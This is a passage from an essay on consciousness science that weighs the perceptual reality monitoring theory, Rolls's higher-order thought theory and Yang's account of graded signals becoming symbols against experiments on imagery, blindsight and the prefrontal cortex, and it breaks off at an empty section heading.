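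Errors in perception probably tend to occur together, because one fault can affect many signals. Suppose that on nine evenings out of ten the woman's discriminator estimates the noise correctly, and each premise it supplies is 99% reliable. On the tenth evening the estimate is wrong and each premise is only 59% reliable. The average is still 95%, but she now has 20 true premises 74% of the time, instead of the 36% she would have if errors were independent. On a bad evening, though, she almost never does, and the discriminator cannot protect her because its own estimate is wrong.

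Shared errors also make averaging less effective. If a quarter of the variance in each glimpse comes from a shared source, such as a smear on her glasses, the error of the average never falls below half that of a single glimpse, however many she takes. The difference between chaining and averaging therefore shrinks as the glimpses share more of their error.

Redundancy can make up for unreliable premises too. If the woman checks each premise three times, using independent evidence, and goes with the majority, its reliability rises from 95% to 99.3%. All 20 are then true 86% of the time. She might instead have two arguments for crossing the road that share no premises, each with ten premises that are 95% reliable. Each argument has only true premises 60% of the time, but at least one of them does 84% of the time.

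She can also correct mistakes as she goes. A check that repaired four out of every five false premises without adding errors would raise reliability from 95% to 99%, and the figure for a chain of 20 from 36% to 82%. A brain with good later checks could use a lenient filter and would miss fewer dogs. But the checks must use information that the original signal did not contain, because going over the same poor glimpse again would only repeat the error.

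### Verdicts and probabilities

The filter in the example accepts or rejects each response and keeps no record of how strong it was. This throws away useful information. If *x* is the strength of the response, the probability that it came from something real is

$$P(\text{real} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2x-2)}}.$$

A response of 1.1 has a 55% chance of being real, and a response of 3 has a 98% chance, but a filter that accepts everything above 1 treats them alike. A stricter filter can discard pieces of evidence that would be convincing together. Suppose the woman's eyes and ears each produce a response of 1.9 to whatever is beside the path, with independent noise. Each response alone is 86% likely to be real, and together they make it 97% likely that something is there. A filter with a criterion of 2 would reject both, leaving her with no evidence that anything is there.

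A brain that passed on probabilities would avoid this, and it might not need a hard filter, because it could let doubtful signals through and give them little weight. Its premises would be no more reliable, and ten premises that were each 84% likely to be true would still all be true only 18% of the time. But the brain could take that uncertainty into account when deciding what to do. Crossing the road is little trouble for the woman, so a modest chance of being bitten may be reason enough to cross.

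This is the most serious difficulty for the multiplicative argument. The argument shows that reasoning must account for unreliable inputs, but a filter is only one way to do that. Anyone defending the filter has to explain why a brain would use verdicts when probabilities contain more information.

One possible answer is that reasoning with probabilities takes a lot of memory and time. If "A or B" and "not A" are certain, B is certain too. If each is only 90% probable, B is guaranteed to be only at least 80% probable, because the doubts about the premises can add up. With 20 premises at 95%, the doubts can add up to 100%, which leaves no guaranteed minimum probability for the conclusion. The reasoner can do better only by knowing how the premises depend on one another, and 20 yes-or-no premises have more than a million possible combinations. With verdicts, the woman can just apply the rule.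 A filter may therefore be a shortcut for reasoners with limited memory and time, though this doesn't show that reasoning would be impossible without one.

People evidently keep some of the graded information. On Brain Inspired, Fleming described experiments by Bahador Bahrami and others in which pairs of people made simple perceptual decisions and told each other how confident they were. The pairs could reach better joint answers than either person could alone, so they were able to use more than a yes or no from perception. But these were single decisions, and people might lose track of their confidence over a chain of ten.

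PRM can accommodate graded confidence, because Michel's discriminator also indicates how reliable a signal is. It could send no pointer for the worst signals and attach a confidence grade to the rest. This would keep obvious noise out of reasoning while preserving most of the information in the other signals. The criterion could then be fairly low, and the multiplicative argument would support grading signals at least as much as blocking them.

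### How Rolls corrects the chain

A filter is meant to keep errors out of a chain of reasoning. Rolls instead asks how a brain could find the faulty step in a chain that has already failed. His answer is the higher-order syntactic thought (HOST) theory of consciousness. A HOST is a thought about one's own step-by-step thoughts, and it must itself combine symbols by rules to pick out the parts of the thought it is about. These thoughts need not be in a spoken language.

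Rolls contrasts step-by-step planning with habit. An animal can learn over many trials that a yellow light means food on the left, as rewards gradually strengthen the correct response. A plan that a person makes for a single occasion gets no such training. If it fails, the person learns only that something in it was wrong. Working out which step to blame is a credit assignment problem, which also arises in training artificial neural networks. Engineers solve it there with many examples and an explicit teaching signal, neither of which is available for a single-use plan.

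In Rolls's example, a planner expects that if A does X, B will probably do Y, and then C will be able to do Z. But C cannot do Z. With higher-order thoughts, the planner can recall the steps, consider how likely each one was, and guess that B never did Y. It can then look for a way around that step instead of making random changes to the plan until something works.

Suppose the woman wants the dog off the path and plans to ring the neighbour. She thinks he will answer with probability 0.95, that he will come to his door and call the dog with probability 0.9 if he answers, and that the dog will obey with probability 0.6 if he calls it. The plan should work about 51% of the time. She rings, puts her phone away and waits, but the dog stays where it is. By her estimates, the probability that the plan broke down at each step is:

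- The neighbour did not answer: 10%. (She may have reached a recording.)
- He answered but did not call the dog: 20%.
- He called the dog and it ignored him: 70%.

She should therefore look first at the dog's obedience. If she asks the neighbour to come out with a lead, and this works 90% of the time once he agrees, the whole plan will succeed 77% of the time. If she instead only made certain that he answers the phone, it would succeed 54% of the time.

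The calculation depends on her having different probabilities for different steps. If a filter had given her ten perceptual premises all marked as true, she would have no reason to suspect one more than another. Michel's pointers might help, since her belief system could follow a pointer back to the original signal and recheck it. But this would work only while the signal lasted, whereas a probability stored with each premise would still be useful after the signal was gone.

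Correction also requires the brain to notice that its reasoning has failed, which may happen too late if the first sign is a bite. It works best when there are few errors to find. With no filter, ten inputs from the earlier example contain at most one false input only about 1% of the time, so correcting a single input would rarely be enough to fix the argument. With a criterion of 2, they contain at most one false input 93% of the time. A brain that corrects its reasoning in the way Rolls describes therefore still benefits from a filter, and Rolls himself gives the system a high threshold for incoming signals.

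Rolls suggests that the correction happens in working memory, short-term memory in which people can rearrange items as well as hold them. He suggests that the prefrontal cortex contributes, especially the left inferior frontal gyrus, which is involved in language. He grants that research on how neurons implement syntax is at an early stage. A working model he cites handles only simple sentences with a subject, a verb and an object.

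### Why Rolls ties correction to consciousness

Rolls proposes that phenomenal consciousness is present when the HOST system is at work. He proposes this partly because he is dissatisfied with global workspace theories, which hold that a state becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough. He objects that these theories do not specify how widely the brain must broadcast it. Like Armstrong's driver, a person can drive for a short time while conscious only of a conversation, even though driving takes a great deal of processing across the brain. Rolls thinks that a particular kind of computation must be what makes processing conscious.

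Rolls thinks using language is too undemanding to be that computation. The psychologist Larry Weiskrantz used to ask him each morning how he was. When Rolls answered "Fine", Weiskrantz told him he had no right to say so, because he had not reflected on it. Rolls took the joke seriously. A system could produce and understand sentences without thinking about its own thoughts, and he believes such a system would not be conscious.

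Mental arithmetic is a more direct example. Rolls imagines working through a list of numbers, hearing that he has made a mistake, and going back over the steps to find it. He is clearly conscious while doing this, and it is the kind of correction his theory describes. He also argues that the theory explains why people seem to have only one stream of consciousness. Keeping track of which symbol plays which role is hard for neural networks, so the brain can manage only a few such combinations at once and has to work through them in series.

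To reason correctly about a touch, a planning system may need information about how light or strong it was, so its symbols must carry detailed information about what they stand for. Rolls thinks only a very special machine could use sights, pains and hunger in this kind of planning while leaving them unconscious. He finds it simpler to suppose that people feel them because the planning system uses them.

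### Objections to Rolls's theory

Rolls himself raises the main objection when he asks why correcting a plan should feel like anything. He replies that it is very hard to conceive of someone thinking about her own thoughts without it feeling like something to her. He admits that this is a plausibility argument and that the evidence is circumstantial and may remain so. The alternative may be hard to imagine only because people know this kind of thinking from the inside. Block's superblindsight patient can reason with information he does not consciously experience, and one could imagine a similar patient who corrects his plans by hunches that simply come to him.

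The evolutionary part of Rolls's theory explains why plan correction might evolve, though its connection with experience remains a separate hypothesis. Finding the weak step in a plan is useful, so natural selection could favour a brain that does it. But Rolls holds that causes operate within a level of description, as one step of a program leads to the next, and not between levels, as from software to hardware. On his own account, therefore, the practical benefit comes from the computation rather than the feeling.

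Computers raise a problem for the same connection, because many programs check the work of other programs and Rolls does not want to count them all as conscious. He excludes supervisors that apply fixed rules, and he requires the symbols to be grounded, meaning that they refer to things in the world that the system deals with. He thinks a computer that met these conditions and corrected one-off plans would probably be conscious. Grounding explains how the symbols could be about dogs and roads, but it is less clear why it should determine whether a checker feels anything.

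Rolls also describes a much simpler kind of monitoring, which he thinks may have little to do with consciousness. One network of neurons selects between two options, and its winning neurons fire faster when the evidence is clear. A second network takes those firing rates as input and classifies the choice as reliable or unreliable. An unreliable choice can trigger a change of strategy. PRM's discriminator is more like this second network than like a planner. If Rolls is right, PRM may describe a useful filter without explaining consciousness.

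Lau would reply that Rolls asks for too much. On Brain Inspired, he used dreams to distinguish the automatic monitoring that PRM describes from explicit reflection on oneself. Ordinary dreams are vivid, but dreamers rarely notice anything odd. In lucid dreams, dreamers realise they are dreaming, so reflection has returned. Fleming added that the few existing studies link lucidity to brain activity similar to that of waking reflection. If reflection is largely absent from ordinary dreams, experience does not seem to depend on it. Rolls could answer that dreamers still make and revise plans, though badly.

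Animals and infants raise a similar problem. Rolls suggests that much animal behaviour could depend on rewards and habits without any felt experience, and that experience may belong mainly to humans and to animals close to them that can manipulate symbols. On this view, a dog that yelps when someone steps on its paw may feel nothing. Lau, by contrast, works on the assumption that monkeys have experiences much like ours, though he concedes that this is partly wishful thinking because consciousness research relies on monkeys. Rolls also says that current theories are too incomplete to draw implications from, and that researchers should first identify the computation in humans and then look for it in other species.

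Simple experiences are perhaps the hardest case for Rolls. The woman might stop to look at a red sky with no plan in mind and no mistake to correct, and she would still see the red. Rolls allows for this by saying that people are conscious of sensory states because these are used by the planning system "or are available to be used" by it. But elsewhere he says that people become conscious of information when the HOST system becomes engaged in processing it. If the system has to be engaged, the theory implies that every idle glance involves some higher-order thought. If availability is enough, the correction of plans no longer explains why she sees the sky, and Rolls's view becomes close to an interface view, on which a sight is conscious because it can enter her reasoning.

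## Evidence that a filter governs what people are aware of

A filter would help a reasoner, but human brains may not have one. If they do, and it determines what people are aware of, researchers should be able to cause it to make errors. People should mistake a strong enough mental image for something in the world, and they should miss a real stimulus when the filter is set for more noise than there is. Experiments have produced apparent cases of both. But researchers infer what people experience from what they say or which button they press, so in most of these cases the filter may have changed the experience, or the person may have judged an unchanged experience differently.

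### Mistaking imagination for perception

In 1910, the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a spot on a wall while she secretly projected pictures of the same objects there. All the participants mistook the pictures for things they were imagining.

The trick works badly on people who know that real pictures may appear, because they start looking for them. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, therefore used it only once on each person. Their online participants looked at flickering visual noise, imagined a grating (a pattern of stripes) tilted to the left or right, and rated how vivid their mental image was from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, a real grating slowly appeared in the noise until it was just about strong enough to detect. For some people it had the tilt they were imagining, and for others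 it was perpendicular to that. Participants then said whether a grating had really been on the screen.

Dijkstra and Fleming compared three hypotheses. In the table, *X* is the strength of the signal from the screen, *V* is the strength of the imagery, and α is a weight. A person judges the grating real when the evidence exceeds a threshold, which was 2.5 in the simulations.

| Hypothesis | Evidence that the grating is real | Effect of imagining the same tilt |
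|---|---|---|
| Separate signals | *X* | None |
| Imagery cancels perception | α*X* − *V* | Fewer people judge the grating real |
| Mixed signals | α*X* + *V* | More people judge the grating real |

If the signals mix, an image that contributes 1.5 and a grating that contributes 1.2 cross the threshold together, though neither would alone. An image tilted the other way doesn't help, because the model keeps separate totals for left and right tilts.

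The results fit the mixing hypothesis. Of the 146 people who imagined the same tilt, 41% judged the grating real, compared with 25% of the 126 who imagined the other tilt. Among those who imagined the same tilt, people who judged the grating real rated their imagery on that trial as more vivid (3.12 on average) than people who did not (2.16). If imagery cancelled perception, both differences should have been reversed.

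The 25% figure measures how often people recognised the grating on the screen. A larger share may have believed that some grating was there, because Dijkstra and Fleming excluded 36 of their 400 recruits for reporting a grating with the wrong tilt. Among people who imagined a different tilt from the one on the screen, this exclusion removed anyone who mistook their mental image for a real grating.

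People who judged the grating real were correct, so this experiment alone doesn't show that anyone confused imagination with perception. The imagery may just have helped them see. Reeves (2026) argues in *Imagery* that imagining a matching stimulus boosts the signal from a real one, while imagery of any kind adds noise that grows with the signal. On this account, imagery helps people detect faint stimuli but makes clear ones harder to detect, which could also explain why Perky's participants missed her pictures.

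Reeves's account is harder to reconcile with Dijkstra and Fleming's second experiment. No grating appeared on the tenth trial, so better sensitivity could not have revealed one. The researchers kept recruiting until 40 people had reported one anyway, about 12% of the final sample of 339. These people rated their imagery at 2.80 on average, compared with 2.29 for those who correctly said there was only noise.

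Other experiments give less support to the idea that imagery helps a signal cross a fixed threshold. If imagery adds to the signal on every trial, it should make people readier to say yes, just as a lower criterion would. Reeves reports this readiness on a scale where zero is neutral and higher values mean more reluctance. In a 2021 experiment by Dijkstra and others, imagining a grating parallel to the target lowered the value from 0.51 to 0.29. But in an older experiment by Segal and Fusella, imagery raised it from 0.55 to 0.85, and Reeves found no effect in his own experiment.

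The vividness ratings also suggest that people don't all use the same threshold. In the first experiment, people who imagined the matching tilt and judged the grating real gave an average rating of 2.11 on the first nine trials and 3.12 on the tenth. For those who judged it imagined, the average fell from 2.48 to 2.16. If everyone used the same threshold, people with generally vivid imagery should have been more likely to call the grating real, but they were less likely. Perhaps each person compares a signal with their own usual level, much as PRM's discriminator detects departures from a baseline. This can't fully explain the results, because people who reported a non-existent grating in the second experiment showed no such rise from their earlier ratings, which already averaged 2.78.

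PRM's defenders also have to explain why matching imagery didn't make the grating seem less real. Michel lists voluntary control among the discriminator's cues, and these participants were deliberately imagining the grating, so one would expect their brains to discount the imagined signals. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) treats control as graded evidence that the brain weighs together with sensory detail. Neither cue is decisive alone, since images sometimes come to mind involuntarily and people also use top-down control when they attend to something real.

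It is also unclear what the 40 people experienced. The stripes may have looked real to them, or they may have noticed that an ordinary mental image was vivid and wrongly concluded that something was on the screen. Dijkstra and Fleming distinguish between knowing that something is real and experiencing it as real. They suggest that Perky's participants may have experienced her pictures as real but attributed them to imagination because they could think of no other explanation. In the online experiments, people may instead have judged an image to be real without experiencing it as real. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, looked for signs that people have insight into such errors, and found that confidence ratings did not reveal them. This is weak evidence against the idea that people merely guessed from the vividness of an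 image, though people can also be confident in a bad inference.

### Brain activity during the confusion

Dijkstra and Fleming also reanalysed brain scans of 35 people who had rated the visibility of briefly shown pictures and the vividness of imagined ones. Both ratings varied with activity in the pre-supplementary motor area, the anterior insula and the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. A classifier trained to separate high from low ratings in one task could also do so in the other, although its accuracy was only 52% or 53%, where chance was 50%. The brain therefore seems to register the strength of seen and imagined things in a partly similar way. A reality threshold would need this, but a brain could register strength without using it to decide what is real.

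*A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, von Rein, Kok and colleagues, 2025) is a more direct test. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, people in a scanner imagined a striped pattern and said whether a faint one was really on the screen, which it was in half of the trials. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region near the temples, predicted whether they would call a pattern real, even when they had only imagined it. The researchers think this activity sums perception and imagery, and that the anterior insula compares the sum with a threshold.

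In the commentary *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, Nakamura and Lau (2025) describe the fusiform signals as ones that higher brain regions monitor. The scans are consistent with this, but they don't show which region influences which. Insula activity could reflect the effort of deciding, and fusiform activity could rise because a person has begun to believe that a pattern is there. Dijkstra told Scientific American that her group plans to stimulate the fusiform gyrus and test whether things then seem more or less real. Her current project combines brain stimulation with more precise imaging to examine how sensory strength and cognitive control affect these judgments (CORDIS, *How the brain distinguishes reality from imagination*).

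Recordings from single neurons give a different reason to doubt that the brain has a separate monitor. Wadia and colleagues recorded from the ventral temporal cortex, which contains the fusiform gyrus, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for clinical reasons. About 40% of the neurons tuned to objects became active again when the patients imagined the objects. But as Fleming and Dijkstra (2026) point out in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, Wadia's team could also train a decoder to tell seen objects from imagined ones using only a few neurons in this region. Visual cortex therefore contains enough information to make the distinction, and the brain might use that information there, without sending anything to a monitor elsewhere. PRM's defenders can reply that something in the brain has to do what the decoder did, and that the discriminator is a candidate.

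### When visual activity is noisier than usual

PRM predicts mistakes whenever the noise in the visual system changes but the discriminator's estimate of it does not. Rahnev and colleagues (2012) tested a similar case by disturbing the visual cortex with magnetic pulses while people performed a visual discrimination task. Michel reports that the added noise made people less accurate but more confident.

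Signal detection theory can explain how a person becomes less accurate but more confident. Suppose she must say whether a grating tilts left or right, and she answers "left" when her visual system's response is negative and "right" when it is positive. A right-tilted grating produces responses with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and she feels confident whenever a response is above 1.5 or below -1.5. She is right 84% of the time and confident 31% of the time. If a magnetic pulse raises the standard deviation to 1.5, she is right only 75% of the time, but she is confident 42% of the time because more of her responses are extreme. If she knew about the extra noise, she could require a more extreme response before feeling confident.

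The excitability of neurons in the visual cortex also varies from moment to moment without any interference. Michel cites several experiments that compared people's answers with how excitable these neurons were just before a stimulus. When excitability was high, people more often reported stimuli that weren't there. In discrimination tasks, they rated visibility and confidence higher but were no more accurate. A discriminator that assumed constant excitability would make these errors. In the earlier example with a sensitivity of 1.5 and a criterion of 0.75, moving both bell curves up by half a standard deviation raises hits from 77% to 89% and false alarms from 23% to 40% without changing sensitivity.

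The same arithmetic also fits the view that only judgment changed, because the fixed criterion could belong either to a mechanism that controls experience or to the person deciding what to answer. Participants who did not know that their visual systems had become noisier would interpret strong responses as good evidence and feel too sure of themselves. Visibility ratings are closer to experience than confidence ratings, but people still have to decide what counts as a "3" for visibility. However, Iemi and Busch, whom Michel cites, concluded in 2018 that excitability biases "subjective perception rather than decision-making".

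Even if they are right, the change in perception need not involve a filter. *In Consciousness We Trust*, Phillips and Brown's review of Lau's book of that name, describes "local" theories, on which certain activity in sensory areas is enough for conscious perception. On such a theory, more activity in visual cortex could produce a stronger experience without any further mechanism misjudging that activity. The experiments show that some estimate of strength fails to allow for changes in noise, but not that this estimate determines what becomes conscious.

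### Peripheral vision and vanishing images

Most people have the impression that they see a whole scene clearly, although vision away from the centre of gaze is poor. In several experiments, participants reported more non-existent stimuli in the periphery and were too confident about what they saw there. Researchers call this subjective inflation. In terms of PRM, Michel suggests that the discriminator may underestimate how noisy peripheral vision is, or may make a wrong assumption about the shape of the noise distribution.

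Phillips and Brown note that Lau's discussion can be read in two ways. On the first reading, people have sparse peripheral experience but wrongly judge it to be rich, because they apply a lenient criterion to unconscious signals. On the second, the discriminator itself applies the lenient criterion and marks weak signals as real, which gives people a rich but unreliable experience. Both readings predict the same false alarms, but only the second supports PRM as a theory of experience. Phillips and Brown find the second more interesting because it explains rich experience without appealing to a local theory.

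Vanishing images are harder to attribute to judgment. Researchers can fit a person with a contact lens that carries a tiny projector, which keeps an image at the same place on the retina however the eye moves. Things in the world don't normally follow eye movements, so a discriminator should treat such a signal as coming from inside. The image does disappear in most cases. Adaptation, in which neurons stop responding to an unchanging stimulus, could explain part of this, but Rozhkova and Nikolaev (2015), whose review Michel cites, concluded that it was not enough. They proposed an "interpretation mechanism", which Michel compares to the discriminator.

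In motion-induced blindness, a bright yellow disc disappears from view when it stays still in front of a moving grid of blue crosses. New and Scholl suggest that the visual system treats the disc as a blind spot caused by damage to the eye, rather than as something in the world, because such a blind spot would also stay fixed while the scene moved.

The disc disappears even though it is bright and the viewer knows it is on the screen, and the viewer has no obvious reason to become cautious about reporting it. This is good evidence that the brain can remove a strong signal from experience because of what probably caused the signal. It is weaker evidence for PRM's particular arrangement, because New and Scholl place the decision in the visual system, where it could happen before anything reaches a monitor between perception and belief.

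### Blindsight

Blindsight would be the opposite of the cases with too much noise. Ko and Lau (2012) proposed that damage to the primary visual cortex lowers both signal and noise activity throughout the visual system, and that the brain keeps using its old estimate of the noise.

The firing rates from the earlier example show how this could leave someone able to guess well. Suppose the injury lowers the baseline from 40 hertz to 20, while the standard deviation stays at 5 and the criterion at 47.5, and a stimulus raises the rate to only 25. The signal is now 4.5 standard deviations below the criterion, so the discriminator almost never accepts it. The patient says he sees nothing, but if the experimenter presents the stimulus in one of two intervals and makes him choose, he can pick the interval with more activity and will be right 76% of the time. If the discriminator learned the new baseline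 and lowered its criterion to 27.5, it would accept the signal 31% of the time. On this account, patients should regain some awareness if their brains can learn the new baseline.

In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), the philosopher Ian Phillips argues instead that the patients have conscious vision that is weak and unlike normal sight, and that they answer cautiously when an experimenter asks whether they saw anything. Someone with only a vague sense that something happened may reasonably say no. Forced choices remove the effect of this caution because the patient has to pick one of the options. The calculation above works just as well on this view, but the criterion of 47.5 would apply to what the patient is willing to call seeing.

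Michel and Lau replied the same year, accepting that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli. But they argued that a criterion can affect more than how people choose to respond, since it might also operate within perception. They also held that some patients' awareness was clearly worse than their ability to discriminate stimuli would predict. If so, blindsight would still separate awareness from visual ability, even if patients had some of both.

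Much of the evidence comes from one patient, known as GY. In a 2008 experiment by Persaud and Cowey, a stimulus appeared in one of two intervals, and GY had to name the interval in which it had not appeared. When the stimulus was in his blind field, he wrongly named the interval that contained it more often than chance. Even faint awareness of the stimulus should have let him avoid that answer. In a later experiment, GY bet on his own answers, and his bets seemed to track his accuracy less well for the blind field than for the sighted one. Caution would explain why he placed fewer high bets, but it less easily explains why his bets tracked his accuracy poorly.

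Phillips and Brown are not persuaded. Lau admits that bias and weak awareness are problems for many studies of unconscious perception, and they see no reason to exempt these two. A degraded experience might also be too confusing to use when instructions are unusual or money is at stake. Both sides can therefore accept that GY discriminates better than his reports suggest. They disagree about whether his criterion affects what he experiences or only what he says and does about it. If Phillips is right, PRM loses one of its main examples of perception without consciousness.

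### The prefrontal cortex

Lau places the discriminator in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Michel cites recordings in which activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex differed between things in view and things held in memory. In one study, the visual cortex represented seen and remembered contents in similar ways, but the rhythms of activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex differed. A discriminator should produce this sort of difference, but it could also arise because the brain keeps track of its current task, which differs between looking and remembering.

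The size of the paracingulate sulcus, a fold on the inner side of the frontal lobe, also correlates with performance on reality monitoring tasks. Its shape helps distinguish people with schizophrenia who hallucinate from those who do not. But reality monitoring tasks commonly ask people to remember whether they saw or imagined something earlier, and someone can forget which it was without having confused sight with imagination at the time.

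Studies of patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex give stronger evidence about causes. In 2014, Fleming and colleagues found that patients with damage to the front part of the prefrontal cortex were worse at judging their own accuracy on a perceptual task, though not on a memory task. This suggests that the region helps people evaluate their perception. The patients' experiences may not have changed, however, since they could have seen normally but misjudged their accuracy.

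People with prefrontal damage don't generally go blind, which is a problem for any theory that says the region is necessary for conscious sight. Odegaard, Knight and Lau argued in 2017 that a few null findings should not falsify prefrontal theories, because a small or one-sided injury may spare enough of a distributed mechanism to keep it working. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theories hard to test with lesions unless their defenders say how much damage should stop the mechanism from working.

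Brain scans cannot easily settle this, because people who see a stimulus usually also have more information about it and perform better. Greater prefrontal activity may therefore reflect performance rather than awareness. Lau considers this the field's most serious and most neglected confound. Persaud and colleagues addressed it in GY by matching his performance in the blind and sighted fields, and still found more prefrontal and parietal activity when he was aware of the stimuli. Michel adds that prefrontal activity differs between conscious and unconscious perception whether or not people have to report what they see. But removing the need to report doesn't stop people from noticing and thinking about what they see.

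In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published the largest test of this kind, a collaboration between a neutral team and supporters of two rival theories. In global neuronal workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex plays an important part in broadcasting conscious contents. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how a network is connected, and its supporters expect the relevant network to be mostly at the back of the brain. The consortium showed 256 people clearly visible images, including faces and letters, for different lengths of time and recorded their brain activity with three methods.

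The results contradicted some of each theory's predictions. The inferior frontal cortex carried some information about what people saw, but the prefrontal cortex represented certain features only to a limited extent. Workspace theorists had also predicted a second burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared, but the consortium mostly did not find it. Activity in the occipital and lateral temporal cortex lasted as long as the image did, as integrated information theorists had predicted, but the consortium did not find the sustained synchronisation they expected within the back of the brain.

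The consortium was not testing PRM. Because pointers don't copy visual content, Michel expects prefrontal activity to show whether a person is conscious of a stimulus, but not necessarily which stimulus it is. Limited information about images in the prefrontal cortex is therefore less of a problem for PRM than for a workspace theory. The duration of the activity may be more of a problem, because if the discriminator has to keep marking a signal as real for as long as the person sees it, some prefrontal activity should presumably last as long as the image. Pointers might involve too few neurons for these methods to detect, but that would need separate evidence. The experiment also could not show what distinguishes seen stimuli from unseen ones, because people could clearly see all the images.

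### A filter, a sign of awareness, or awareness itself

PRM makes three claims that need different evidence: that the brain filters perceptual signals by their likely source, that the filter's classifications correlate with awareness, and that these classifications are part of what makes a perception conscious.

The evidence for filtering is fairly good. People rarely confuse imagination with sight even though the two share neurons, and vanishing images suggest that the brain discards strong signals that behave as if they came from the eye. But many animals must solve the same problem without a prefrontal cortex. Phillips and Brown ask how these animals cope with sensory noise, and whether their mechanism is also connected with consciousness. If a brain has filters in several places, finding one doesn't show that it is the one PRM describes.

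To show that a filter's verdicts go along with awareness, researchers have to separate the filter's criterion from people's willingness to say yes. Payments offer a partial test. If people earn more for hits and lose little for false alarms, they will say yes more often, but a criterion applied automatically, before they form a belief, should shift much less. Researchers could then stimulate a suspected filter while activity in visual cortex stays the same. If the stimulation changed people's ratings of how visible things were, and payments did not change those ratings in the same way, it would be much less plausible that the stimulation had changed only their judgments.

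Even a perfect match between the filter's verdicts and awareness would not prove that the verdicts are part of what makes a perception conscious. The filter might send feedback that strengthens activity in visual cortex, and that activity might produce the experience. Or the experience might occur first, and the filter might only control whether the person can report it or use it in reasoning. People could not report an experience that never passed the filter, so their silence would not show whether the experience was missing or only cut off from belief.

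## How graded signals become symbols

If the filter accepts the signal from the shape beside the path, the woman's belief system can draw on activity in her visual cortex that represents something low and dark, with a certain size and distance. But she can't apply the rule "a dog or a bush, not a dog, so a bush" until her brain recodes this graded signal into symbols, because the rule needs a symbol for "dog" that is the same in both premises.

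Yang proposes that conscious access is the recoding of graded signals into symbols. On his account, a person consciously accesses a state when the brain holds it in both graded and symbolic formats at once, and the person can report it.

### The continuous and discrete systems

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one. Yang objects that people can make practised logical inferences quickly, while a decision based on noisy sensory evidence can take seconds. He instead divides the mind by the format of its information, which can be graded signals or symbols.

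His System C, for "continuous", represents the world with quantities such as firing rates. Its many parts work in parallel, each on its own sense or movement. It fills in gaps between past experiences well, so an animal that has watched predators run at 10 and 20 kilometres an hour can anticipate one that runs at 15. But its representations are hard to transfer. Two brain areas encode the same object in different patterns, the pattern for an object can drift over days or weeks while behaviour stays the same, and no two brains share the same patterns. The woman can tell her neighbour that his dog is out, even though she could not give him a copy of her visual activity.

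To tell him, she needs System D (for "discrete"), which works with symbols that Yang also calls tokens. A token's role doesn't depend on how strong the input was or which sense it came from. DOG is the same token whether she sees, hears or remembers the dog, and she can use it to think about a dog that is nowhere near her.

System D mostly handles one thing at a time. The woman can walk, listen to music and look around all at once, but she can't solve two arithmetic problems simultaneously. Yang argues that this limit arises because a token must mean the same thing across all the senses, which forces all symbolic processing through a common pathway. But tokens can keep the same meaning without a common pathway, because two processors can use the same code, just as two people can speak the same language. The limit probably needs another explanation.

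Because System D is so narrow, something must choose what enters it. Yang suggests that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, select states by how much they matter to the person's goals, then release the thalamus to pass them on. PRM's discriminator instead selects signals by whether they reflect the world. A burst of noise that resembled a dangerous dog would matter a lot to the woman, so Yang's gate might let it through. His theory therefore leaves open how the brain tells such noise from signals that reflect the world, which is the problem PRM is meant to solve. A brain could need both mechanisms.

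### From many graded states to one token

Yang describes the recoding as a map. Let *M* be the set of states that System C can be in, and let *S* be the set of tokens. If *N*(*x*) is a neighbourhood of states around some state *x*, the map *T* assigns the whole neighbourhood to one token *s*:

$$T: N(x) \subset M \longrightarrow s \in S.$$

The dog looks different from the front and from the side, at noon and at dusk, and each view produces a different state in System C. The map sends all of these states to DOG and discards their differences, which is why the woman can use the same DOG in both premises. The map also keeps some structure, because nearby neighbourhoods usually go to related tokens, so DOG should be nearer to WOLF than to BUSH.

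A brain could carry out such a map by letting its activity settle. Yang's main candidate is a model in which activity in one area drives a second area, where neurons compete and strengthen their connections until a small, stable group is active. A simple equation shows how settling can turn a graded quantity into a category. Let *x* run from −1, for activity typical of a bush, to 1, for activity typical of a dog, and let it change according to

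$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3.$$

If *x* starts at 0.1 or 0.9, it ends at 1, and if it starts at −0.1, it ends at −1. The two dog-like states, 0.1 and 0.9, start 0.8 apart and end at the same point, while 0.1 and −0.1 start only 0.2 apart and end 2 apart. So the final state, like a filter's verdict, doesn't record how good the evidence was.

Yang thinks the brain forms tokens only for neighbourhoods that have distinct consequences and are useful to reason with, and that it does this partly by replaying past experiences during sleep and rest. The woman has a token for dogs because dogs bite, but probably none for the particular pattern of greys in the hedge.

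### The loose inverse and mental imagery

Yang adds a map in the other direction, from a token back to a neighbourhood of graded states:

$$T^{-1}: s \in S \longrightarrow N'(x') \subset M.$$

He calls this an inverse only loosely, because many states map to the same token and DOG alone isn't enough to identify which one produced it. When the woman pictures a dog in her kitchen, the token starts activity in roughly the region that seeing a dog would activate, and System C fills in the coat and ears from what it has learned about dogs.

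On this account, the imagined dog is represented in both formats at once, so it can be conscious without any mechanism misclassifying it as real. This avoids the problem imagery causes for PRM. But the account doesn't explain how the woman knows that the dog in her kitchen is imaginary. She might be able to tell from the direction of the translation, if her brain keeps a record of it.

*Are we ever aware of concepts?* gives a reason to doubt that tokens themselves reach awareness. It argues that a person who hears "taller than Tom" can be aware of how the words sound, but that their combined meaning may be too abstract to enter awareness. She can picture someone standing next to a shorter Tom, but no picture shows that only relative height matters. Yang can reply that he is explaining access rather than experience. Someone who understands the phrase can infer that a person taller than Tom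 is also taller than anyone shorter than Tom. That is enough for access in Block's sense, regardless of what understanding the phrase feels like.

### What arithmetic errors could show

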